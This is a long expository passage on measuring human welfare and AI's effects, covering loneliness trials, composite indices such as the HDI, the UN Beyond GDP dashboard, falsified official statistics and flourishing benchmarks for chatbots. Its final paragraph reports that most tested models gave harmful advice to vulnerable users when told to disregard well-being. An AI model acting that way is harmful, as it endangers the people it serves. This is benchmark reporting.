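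Smaller trials have had mixed results. In an experiment with 296 new university students, some messaged a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks, some messaged another new student and some wrote a sentence in a journal (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only the students who messaged a person became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of talking to Replika, a companion app, with playing word games and found no significant effect on social health overall among 183 people.

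*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) contains the main result in chatbots' favour. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each chatbot session and, on most days, less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so a before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no significant differences in loneliness or dependence between the groups. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

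The results are consistent if a chatbot lifts people's mood for an hour but, over weeks, replaces some of their contact with other people. Even so, the trials measure only the effect of one person changing their habits. Most of the friends Zhao and colleagues' participants turned to could keep using AI. If everyone gave it up together, those friends might need more company themselves or have less time to help.

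## Composite indices and the United Nations dashboard

In the chatbot trials, some people enjoyed each conversation but were lonelier a month later. Deciding whether they were better off overall requires a judgement about how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. A composite index builds that judgement into a formula and gives one number, as the study of England did with wages, health, hours and inequality. A dashboard reports each measure separately and leaves the judgement to the reader.

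### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It grew out of the work of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who thought that income and satisfaction were both poor guides to how well people live, because income is only a means and people in bad conditions often learn to be satisfied with little.

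Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. He used "functionings" for what a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in local life, and "capability" for the range of functionings open to them. Someone fasting for religious reasons eats as little as someone starving, but has more capability because they could choose to eat.

Statisticians can't easily observe options that people don't take up. Marc Fleurbaey's *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) describes one workaround, which values a person's opportunities at the average outcome of people with the same parental background and place of origin. The HDI's designers took a simpler approach and combined three achievements that widen almost anyone's options, a long life, schooling and income. Sen doubted that a single number could capture people's opportunities. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist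 who led the project, persuaded him that only a number as crude as GDP could compete with it.

The UNDP first converts each achievement into a score from 0 to 1, according to where a country falls between a fixed minimum and maximum. It now measures life expectancy between 20 and 85 years and income per person between $100 and $75,000 at PPP, on a logarithmic scale. The index is then the geometric mean of the three scores:

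HDI = (life × education × income)^(1/3)

A country with a life expectancy of 65, an education score of 0.5 and an income of $5,000 has a life score of 45/65 = 0.69 and an income score of ln(50)/ln(750) = 0.59. Its HDI is 0.59.

Until 2010 the UNDP added the three scores in the Human Development Index and divided by three, so a country could make up for very poor schooling with enough income. It now multiplies them, which penalises uneven development.

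### The price of a year of life

Any index that includes both income and lifespan implies a price for a year of life, the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this price for each country. If *Y* is income per person, *Y*ₘᵢₙ the minimum on the income scale and *L* life expectancy, the price is

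*Y* × ln(*Y*/*Y*ₘᵢₙ) / (*L* − 20)

Zimbabwe was then the poorest country in the index, with an income of $176 a year and a life expectancy of 47. The UNDP had set the minimum income at $163, the lowest any country had recorded, which was Zimbabwe's income in 2008.

Losing a year of life expectancy would have cut Zimbabwe's distance above the 20-year minimum from 27 years to 26, or by 3.7%. Its income score would have had to rise by 3.8% to keep its HDI the same. The score is proportional to ln(176/163), which is 0.0767, and raising income from $176 to $176.52 increases this to 0.0797. An extra 52 cents a year per person would therefore have offset the lost year of life expectancy in the HDI.

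Ravallion put the price of an extra year of life expectancy at about $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times that of the poorest. Over an 80-year life, $9,000 a year comes to $720,000, which isn't absurd for a rich country. Zimbabwe's price over a 47-year life comes to about $24.

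The price was so low because Zimbabwe's income score was almost zero, so a few extra cents of income raised the score by a large percentage. The UNDP has since lowered the minimum income to $100. With that minimum, the same formula and Zimbabwean figures give a price of about $3.70, seven times as high.

The UNDP's Francisco Rodríguez replied that such trade-offs were not relevant to the HDI and that it was incorrect to calculate them. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that Rodríguez also defended the new formula on the ground that the old one had assumed the wrong trade-offs. Ravallion is right that the UNDP can't consistently hold both positions. According to Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the index also values schooling at many times its economic return.

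Improving the trade-offs an index implies between its components can make its country rankings worse. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI formula, and *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that it gives more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible country rankings.

### Swapping one country's life for another's

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) took their weights from economic theory and evidence on how people value their lives. They imagine someone who will live as a random resident of some country, without knowing how rich they will be or how long they will live. They ask by what factor, λ, that person's consumption as a random American would have to be multiplied to make the two prospects equally good. If λ is 0.9, moving from the United States to the other country is as bad as losing 10% of one's consumption.

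Their simplest formula, with *e* for life expectancy, *c* for average consumption, ℓ for leisure and σ for the spread of consumption, has four parts:

ln λ = [(*e* − *e*_US) / *e*_US] × [*ū* + ln *c* + *v*(ℓ) − ½σ²]
 + ln *c* − ln *c*_US
 + *v*(ℓ) − *v*(ℓ_US)
 − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

The first line multiplies the proportional difference in lifespan by the value of a year of life in the other country. Jones and Klenow set the constant *ū* to 5 to match American estimates of the value of a statistical life. The second line compares consumption, with the American average set at 1. The third compares leisure, where *v*(ℓ) is −7.1 times the square of the share of waking hours that people work. The last line subtracts a penalty for inequality, because a person who doesn't know their place in society loses more from the chance of being poor than they gain from an equal chance of being rich.

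France and the United States in 2005 show how it works:

| | United States | France | Effect on ln λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consumption (US = 1) | 1 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Life expectancy | 77 | 80 | +0.17 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +0.10 |
| Spread of consumption (σ) | 0.54 | 0.42 | +0.06 |

The effects add up to −0.18, so λ is about 0.83. Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which uses household surveys and also counts inequality in leisure, gives 0.92. French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, so by this measure longer holidays, longer lives and a more equal society made up for most of the apparent gap in living standards. Many African and Latin American countries are further behind the United States on this measure than on GDP per person, mainly because people there die younger.

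The formula has its own problem with poor countries. If average consumption is about 0.7% of the American level, ln *c* is −5 and cancels *ū*, so an extra year of life is worth nothing. The result also depends on everyone having the same preferences. In an appendix, Jones and Klenow add that their index does not capture transitions well because, like period life expectancy, it assumes that the current year's conditions, including death rates and working hours, will last. If AI changed both quickly, the index would be least reliable during the years of greatest interest.

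### Counting how many people there are

Jones and Klenow's index compares the prospects of one resident, so it ignores how many residents there are. Adhami, Bils and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that killed 20% of a population would be a profound tragedy even if the survivors consumed as much as before. Average consumption would not reflect the loss.

In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami and colleagues (2023), who include Jones and Klenow, therefore measure total welfare, the number of people *N* multiplied by the welfare *u*(*c*) each gets from consuming *c*. Measured in units of consumption, its growth is

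growth of total welfare = *v* × growth of *N* + growth of *c*

where *v* = *u*(*c*) / [*u*′(*c*) × *c*] is the value of one more person living for a year, relative to a year's average consumption. The VSL gives an estimate of *v*. In the United States in 2006, a VSL of $7.4 million spread over a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years came to $185,000 a year, or 4.9 times average consumption of $38,000. Across countries since 1960, *v* averages nearly 3, so a population increase of 1% counts for as much as a 3% rise in everyone's consumption.

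By this measure, total welfare has grown by more than 6% a year worldwide over the past six decades, compared with 2% for consumption per person. Mexico and South Africa move sharply up the growth rankings, while China, Germany and Japan fall. The findings still hold when Adhami and colleagues allow for parents choosing how many children to have.

Suppose consumption per person grows by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 0.5%. Average welfare rises, but with *v* at 3, total welfare falls by 0.5% a year. Many countries are heading for something like this, for reasons that have little to do with AI, so total welfare could fall during a decade in which every living person's life improved.

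Whether that would be a decline is a question for moral philosophy. People who are never born don't suffer from not existing, which is a reason to prefer the average. But anyone who thinks human extinction would be bad partly because of the future lives it would prevent already gives some weight to the number of people. If the total is used instead, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could score higher than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

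### The 31 indicators

The United Nations has proposed a dashboard instead of a composite index. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, its member states asked for a limited number of indicators of sustainable development that would go beyond GDP, apply everywhere and leave countries in charge of them. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The group published its proposal, *Counting What Counts* (2026), a year later.

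| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflict; discrimination or harassment; violence by partners against women; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; underused labour; unpaid care and housework; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; children's reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
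| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; Gini index of income inequality; poverty rate; women's hourly pay relative to men's; rural access to roads; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Stock of produced capital; young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

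Because nearly half of the dashboard's 31 indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, many countries already collect the data for them. Mexico has matched data to 21 of the 31, according to the United Nations (2026).

None of the indicators is about AI, though the experts discuss it. They say it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, and cite the pessimists' account of the Industrial Revolution, which the wage estimates only partly support. They expect AI to affect almost every area of their framework, perhaps as profoundly as printing or the internet did. They admit that their indicator of computer skills does not show who gains and who is harmed as life moves online, and that they have no good measure of mental health. The loneliness indicator, which records the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, is probably the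 most useful for measuring AI's effects, given the chatbot trials.

The experts chose a dashboard because it shows where a country is doing well or badly, which a government needs to know before acting. They also discussed a headline number to go with it but couldn't agree on one. Any such number needs weights, and they regard the HDI's equal weights as essentially arbitrary. One option they sketched would start from household disposable income per person, then raise it if inequality was below a fixed reference level and lower it if inequality was above. The other would also deduct for poor health, a bad environment and other shortfalls, with weights based on people's preferences. Researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not for most of the other items.

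Another proposal, published by the World Economic Forum (2026), would merge an improved GDP with an index of the median household's living standards. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) prefer to count how many deprivations each person suffers at once. Their best-known measure multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations those people face. If 20% of people are poor and they face half of the deprivations on average, the index is 0.10. The index falls when poor people face fewer deprivations, even if none of them escapes poverty. However, someone still has to choose the list of deprivations and the cutoffs.

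Governments are now negotiating over the proposal. Spain and Guyana began chairing the talks in the spring, and Malaysia has since replaced Guyana. In September the chairs circulated a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. According to the paper, views are still divided, with some favouring no headline number, some a few and others a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November 2026 with a plan that leads towards a General Assembly resolution.

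### Picking the indicator that suits

According to the United Nations transcript, Lustig herself told governments at the launch that a dashboard can't show whether people are better off overall when its indicators move in different directions. Mixed results also make a dashboard easy to exploit. If AI had no effect on any of the 31 indicators, and each was as likely to improve as to worsen, about 15 would improve by chance. An AI company could publish only those 15, and a critic could publish only the others.

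Publishing every indicator every year would make selective quotation easier to spot, and the experts ask governments to report trends, sources and breaks in the data. But they also encourage each country to tailor the dashboard to its own priorities, which gives governments some choice over what appears. Figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late, so a government could claim success before the data came in. Data on violence by partners cover nearly 80% of countries but only for 2018, so they cannot show a trend.

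Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed responses to the proposal and found that some commentators think 31 indicators are too many to compete with GDP's single figure, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose. Their review also found doubts about whether low-income countries have the statistical capacity to track so many indicators.

Fleurbaey, who advised the experts, thinks there is no need to choose between one number and many. Anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard must be weighting its indicators somehow, so leaving out the weights only hides them. A single index without its components is no better, because people need to know why it changed.

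He proposes several indices instead, one for each main school of thought about a good society, each with its own dashboard. Many of them could use the formula

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *uᵢ*^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

where *uᵢ* is how well off person *i* is and ρ measures how much the school dislikes inequality. If one household has $10,000 and another $90,000, *W* is the plain average of $50,000 when ρ is 0, and only $18,000 when ρ is 2. Utilitarians could simply average life satisfaction. Libertarians could compare people's income after tax with what they earned in the market, which would often make the middle class look worse off than the poor.

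People could still choose the index that made them look best, but they would have to defend the moral view behind it, which is harder than showing that a number has risen. Fleurbaey's plan also has a practical drawback, since governments that cannot agree on one headline number may not agree on four.

A composite index gives its producer less room than a dashboard to pick which results to report, but more room to shape the result through the index's design. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion describes composites with so little theory behind them that the producer can choose almost every part.

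### A Gini-adjusted index for AI

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, applied a composite to AI in June. The Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index combines average output, inequality and prices in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies:

GAGI = [(1 − *G*) × *y* / π] ÷ [the same quantity in 2010]

Here *G* is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, *y* is GDP per person after inflation, and π is the consumer price index. A value above 1 is meant to show that people are better off than in 2010.

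Sen proposed the inequality adjustment in the 1970s. It multiplies mean income by 1 − *G*, which gives the average income of the poorer of two people drawn at random. With a mean of $60,000 and a Gini of 0.418, that is about $35,000.

Kandasamy found that GDP per person stayed above the index in every G7 country from 2010 onwards and that the gap widened after 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The gap was largest in the United States, which also invests the most in AI. Kandasamy says these results do not establish that AI is the cause, but presents the index as an early warning that regulators could use to monitor automation.

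The price adjustment undermines that use. GDP in the formula is already adjusted for inflation, so dividing it by consumer prices removes inflation a second time. If output and inequality stayed the same while all prices and incomes rose by 10%, nobody would be worse off, but the index would fall by 9%. Kandasamy replies, correctly, that consumer prices can diverge from the prices of what a country produces. Dividing GDP in current prices by the consumer index would allow for that, but Kandasamy has not yet tried this version.

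The error accounts for most of the result. The American Gini coefficient rose from 40.0 to 41.8 over the period, which lowers the index by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by 20%. The widening gap after 2022 mostly reflects the worst inflation in decades, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kandasamy's projections have the same error. In the scenario without new policies, prices rise by 3% a year, which cuts the index by a quarter in ten years, while the assumed rise in inequality cuts it by about 2%.

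Even a corrected index would not show the cause. All seven countries got chatbots at about the same time, while they were also recovering from the pandemic and paying more for energy. The gap also widened in Japan and Italy, where AI investment was low. To attribute a change to AI, a researcher would need to compare places or people that differed in their use of it but were otherwise similar, and a national index does not include such a comparison.

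## Official statistics that were falsified or pressured

The mistake in Kandasamy's index was easy to find because the formula and the price data are public. Deliberate distortion is harder to find because the people responsible usually control the data. The fullest account of how they do it concerns another composite index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business.

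### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, scored countries on tasks such as registering a company, getting an electricity connection and paying taxes, using questionnaires completed by local experts. By the 2020 edition it covered 190 economies. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) explains that researchers valued the detail, while governments cared about their overall ranking. India, Russia and Peru all made improving their ranking an official goal.

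In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's support mattered. China had ranked 78th in *Doing Business* the year before and wanted to do better. The law firm WilmerHale later reconstructed what happened from emails, interviews and door records, and reported its findings to the Bank's board in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

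The draft put China 85th. Its score had gone up, but its neighbours in the ranking had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have moved China to 70th. According to the investigators, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. Another idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of averaging them, but the same rule would have lifted other countries too.

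A few managers then looked for individual data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries, and they found three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, for which the team had earlier refused full marks. Experts disagreed about the law and no other country had it, so the managers could award the marks. The three changes raised China's score by almost a point and returned the country to 78th place.

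For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it above Jordan on the list of most improved countries. They also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the same rules the report scored, so the Bank had an interest in showing that its advice worked.

The *Doing Business* scores were public, but the altered ones looked as plausible as the rest. Complaints from whistle-blowers in June 2020 started the inquiry, according to Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. This was more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data and shortly after Simeon Djankov, the manager whom many of the staff feared, had left. The World Bank ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

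Djankov told the investigators that he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition, but they did not find this credible. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered the changes. Georgieva, who by then ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her role in a statement to Devex (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*), and the IMF's board kept her in her post.

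### Argentina's inflation rate

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and neither subsidies nor price controls brought it down. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, suggests that the government understated inflation to hide a rise it expected to be brief, and then found it harder and harder to admit the truth. He thinks this is more likely than the government wanting to save interest on bonds linked to inflation.

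*Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) describes how Argentine officials first tried to identify the shops where statisticians collected prices. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, but Argentines surveyed at the end of the year expected inflation of around 30%.

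Cavallo built an alternative. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software visited supermarket websites every day and recorded the price of every product. Within each category, such as eggs or milk, he averaged the price changes from one day to the next with a geometric mean:

*R*ₜ = Π (*p*ᵢ,ₜ / *p*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ,ₜ is the price of product *i* on day *t*, and *n* is the number of products. Multiplying the daily values of *R* together gives an index for each category. He then combined the category indexes using the official weights. He used the same method for four other Latin American countries, except that Venezuela's data had no categories to weight.

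| Average inflation per year | Online prices | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The match was also good in Colombia and, on average over the period, in Brazil. This makes the Argentine result convincing, because a fault in the method should have appeared elsewhere too. Cavallo also tried a second supermarket with richer customers, then only the goods under price controls, then an exact copy of the official basket of 45 basic foods. By March 2011 the price of the online basket had risen by 91% and that of the official one by 31%. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online price jumped and the official one barely moved.

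Cavallo closely reproduced the official index by taking a third of the inflation he observed. He infers that someone was changing the final total, which only a handful of people saw, and leaving the thousands of individual prices alone. The official series therefore still rose and fell with the true one, so checking whether the two moved together would have found nothing wrong. The manipulation was visible only in the size of the increases.

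The false index also distorted every measure that used it. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimated extreme poverty at 6.7% in early 2011, against an official 2.5%, and overall poverty at 25.9%, against 9.9%. Deflating GDP by the online index cut growth in the year to March 2011 from the official 10% to about 0.5%. This growth estimate is rough because supermarket prices are a poor guide to prices in other parts of the economy, such as construction.

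The IMF found Argentina in breach of its reporting duties in July 2011, censured it in February 2013 and lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index (IMF, 2016). In August 2024, 17 years after the takeover, a court gave the former trade secretary Guillermo Moreno a suspended three-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the sentence in May 2025, leaving the Supreme Court as his only remaining avenue of appeal (Cholila Online, 2025).

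Moreno was convicted of abuse of authority and destroying public records. The courts held that the officials' manoeuvres had totally discredited the official figures (La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno*), so Moreno went too far when he argued that the conviction had cleared the statistics themselves (MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence*, 2024).

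### Cuba's newborn deaths

Cuba's low infant mortality is the best-known achievement of its health system, and its government has a strong incentive to keep the figure low. Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell argue in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* that the low figure is partly the result of manipulation. Cuban doctors face penalties for missing their targets.

Cuba allegedly lowered its reported infant mortality by recording some early neonatal deaths as late fetal deaths. Infant mortality includes early neonatal deaths, which occur within a week of a live birth, but not late fetal deaths, which occur in the womb late in pregnancy. The two share many causes, so their numbers usually stay in proportion. Gonzalez's 2015 study found between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every early neonatal death in the countries with data. *The Myth of Cuban Health* (2021), a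 report by the campaign group Victims of Communism, gives his figure for Cuba as 6.

Suppose hospitals record 60 late fetal deaths and 10 early neonatal deaths. If the true ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths were 3.03, about 17 of those 70 deaths would be early neonatal, and if it were 1.04, about 34 would be. According to FEE, an advocacy group that favours free markets, Gonzalez estimated Cuba's true infant mortality for 2004 at 7.45 to 11.46 per thousand births, compared with the official 5.8.

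Defenders of the figures point to the quality of care. Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* describes a health network so close to local communities that hardly any woman could reach late pregnancy without prenatal care. That could well explain a low death rate, but it does less to explain the ratio, because good prenatal care should also prevent stillbirths. Very good newborn care could raise the ratio without any misreporting, but Cuba's would have to be far better than every other country's in the comparison.

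The ratio is strong circumstantial evidence, but proof would require individual hospital records. No trial or audit like Argentina's has followed. Even by Gonzalez's highest estimate, Cuba's rate was about half the Latin American average at the time, and correcting it would lower Cuban life expectancy by only about five months. Statisticians could avoid the problem by adding the two kinds of death together, since relabelling a death does not change the total.

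### Economic growth seen from space

Governments can falsify GDP more easily where no free press or opposition can contradict them. Honest statisticians can also be in danger there. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the leadership disliked the results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*

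Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, which governments can hardly fake. Economists had proposed this check because growing economies tend to get brighter. It works better for growth than for levels of GDP, since countries with the same income differ in how much light they use (VoxEU).

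Martinez estimated the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light. This percentage was higher in autocracies, and he concluded that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 3% a year would report about 4%. After twenty years, its economy would appear to have grown 2.2-fold when it had grown 1.8-fold.

An earlier draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018) found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification did not explain why reported GDP tracks night-time light differently in autocracies than in democracies. The gap was wider when governments had more to gain from exaggerating growth, such as in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid and so no longer benefited from looking poor.

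Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the excess was in public investment and government consumption, and that autocracies left trade figures alone because other countries can check them. This suggests falsification, but autocracies may really spend a great deal on things that give off little light, such as weapons, and governments of all kinds spend more before elections. The result on foreign aid is harder to explain in these ways.

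The method also could not detect further brightening in city centres where the older satellites' sensors had already reached their maximum. Because 35% is an average for a type of government, it cannot show that any particular country invented its figures in any particular year.

### Pressure without falsification

In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and sharply cut its estimates for the two previous months. President Donald Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of manipulating the figures. He had no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Reuters). Such revisions are normal because the first estimate uses only data from employers who have replied by then.

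There is no evidence that anyone has falsified BLS data since then either. The agency has kept publishing bad news, including job losses and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, to run it, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from the agency, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

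The agency's data have suffered in other ways. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It collected fewer consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked money. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from measuring unemployment in October 2025, the first such gap in its history, and from publishing monthly inflation rates for October or November. The October unemployment data will be permanently missing for anyone studying how AI affected American jobs that autumn.

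Argentina had a dispute in February 2026 over when to introduce a new consumer price index. INDEC, the national statistics agency, was about to switch to an index with more up-to-date spending weights, and the method had been ready for over a year, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned eight days before the release. The economy minister then said the new index would wait until the fall in inflation was "fully consolidated" (Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*). In September a government spokesman accepted that the index needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching (Ámbito's *INDEC*).

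El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports a private estimate that inflation since December 2023 is 344% on the postponed index, 15.5 points more than the official figure. By that estimate, prices are about 3.6% higher than the official index implies. Nobody has falsified anything, since INDEC still follows its published method. But a government that times a change of method according to the result is also gaming the measure.

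### Who produces the figures on AI

Official agencies publish little about AI's benefits, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the job tasks they resemble, using a US government list of occupations. Anthropic publishes the totals, so outsiders can redo the sums, but they cannot see the conversations, which Claude itself sorts. Anthropic also decides which uses count as helping a worker and which as replacing one, while it is selling shares and has reasons to want heavy use and little job loss. The index would be a poor measure of welfare even if every figure were exact, because it records what people use Claude for and not whether they are better off.

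Academics can have commercial ties too. Brynjolfsson, whose surveys put the value of chatbots to American users at $172 billion a year, co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* mentions this when reporting his claim that AI is raising American productivity, which he estimates grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average.

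His interest in the answer doesn't make his claim wrong, and the claim is easier to check than Anthropic's index because it uses official output and employment figures. Anyone can repeat the calculation or dispute the interpretation. The Decoder disputes the interpretation, suggesting that spending on AI infrastructure could account for much of the growth. These checks depend on the BLS, which is one reason its missing data and vacant posts matter for judging AI.

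### What exposes a false figure

A second source of statistics is a safeguard only if the producer of the first has no power over it. Cavallo's prices were useful because the Argentine government could not stop him collecting them, but it did stop others. In February 2011 it threatened several economists with large fines and prison if they went on publishing their own estimates, and most gave in. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, announced that they would no longer publish their own price indexes.

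There is almost no independent source for checking AI companies' usage figures, because nobody else holds the conversations. Household browsing records, such as those Blank and colleagues used, show that someone opened ChatGPT but not what they got out of it. An auditor could check the figures more closely by reclassifying a random sample of conversations, if the company allowed it. Online surveys are a weaker check than they used to be because AI agents can now fill them in.

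Physical traces are harder to suppress, and they would help measure some of AI's promised benefits. If AI cured a common cancer, the death records of many countries would show it. Night lights would show almost nothing, since a better tutor or doctor on a phone doesn't make a town brighter. Data centres' electricity use is visible from outside, but it measures the resources AI uses, not its benefits.

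Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank give outside researchers the data behind its rankings after each edition. Publishing the experts' original answers might have exposed a score that didn't follow from them, though none of the four cases came to light this way. Openness has already helped with AI. Collis published refusal rates that let readers see how much a minority of users raises the average value of chatbots.

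Rules written in advance make it easier to recognise tampering. Weeks before the 2020 *Doing Business* report came out, Djankov changed the method for one indicator after learning that the change would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff believed that this broke Bank policy, but none could produce a written rule. When the Bank raised its poverty line in 2025, the number of people counted as poor changed by far more than any fraud is likely to change it, but the Bank announced the new line and recalculated past figures. Matsumoto has promised a similar approach for American statistics, in which career staff approve any new method and the agency publishes the research behind it beforehand.

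Even good rules depend on people who can safely object. Some *Doing Business* staff were on short-term contracts and would have risked losing the right to live in the United States by speaking up. BLS employees could soon have less protection too. The Trump administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal workers, which unions believe would make them easier to dismiss. Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, fears that statisticians will be among them, although they produce data and don't make policy.

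## Proposals to judge AI systems by human flourishing

Official statistics arrive late, cover whole populations and rarely show what caused a change. Several groups have therefore proposed judging AI systems directly by their effect on human flourishing. Most follow Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He divides it into six domains, including happiness, health and financial security, and the Global Flourishing Study asks people about all six.

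### Benchmarks for chatbots

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a fixed set of 1,229 questions for comparing AI models. The researchers built it with Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. The questions cover VanderWeele's six domains plus a seventh, faith and spirituality. Some have right answers and come from exams in subjects such as anatomy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, and another AI model, acting as an expert, marks each reply against a checklist.

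The overall score is a geometric mean, like the Human Development Index. The 28 models averaged 60 out of 100. The best, OpenAI's o3, got 72, and none reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

It is hard to say what these scores measure. A model's health score depends partly on how well it does on medical exams. GPT-4o mini scored 85% on the character questions that asked for advice but 6% on those with right answers, although guessing on the original four-option questions would score about 25%. A gap that large probably has more to do with the questions' format than with the model's character.

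The choice of domains also affects the scores. o3 got 43 on faith, and leaving that domain out would raise its overall score from 72 to 78. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. Gloo also runs a version that marks replies from a Christian point of view and takes marks off neutral, secular answers. Under that version, the scores of Anthropic's models fell significantly and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 family fell least, according to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026). Since the models were the same, a company's standing depends on the idea of a good life used in the marking.

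HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, scores AI models on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and healthy relationships. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes its 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The testers ran 15 models with their ordinary settings, then with instructions to put well-being first, then with instructions to disregard it. All 15 behaved acceptably by default. When told to disregard well-being, ten turned harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

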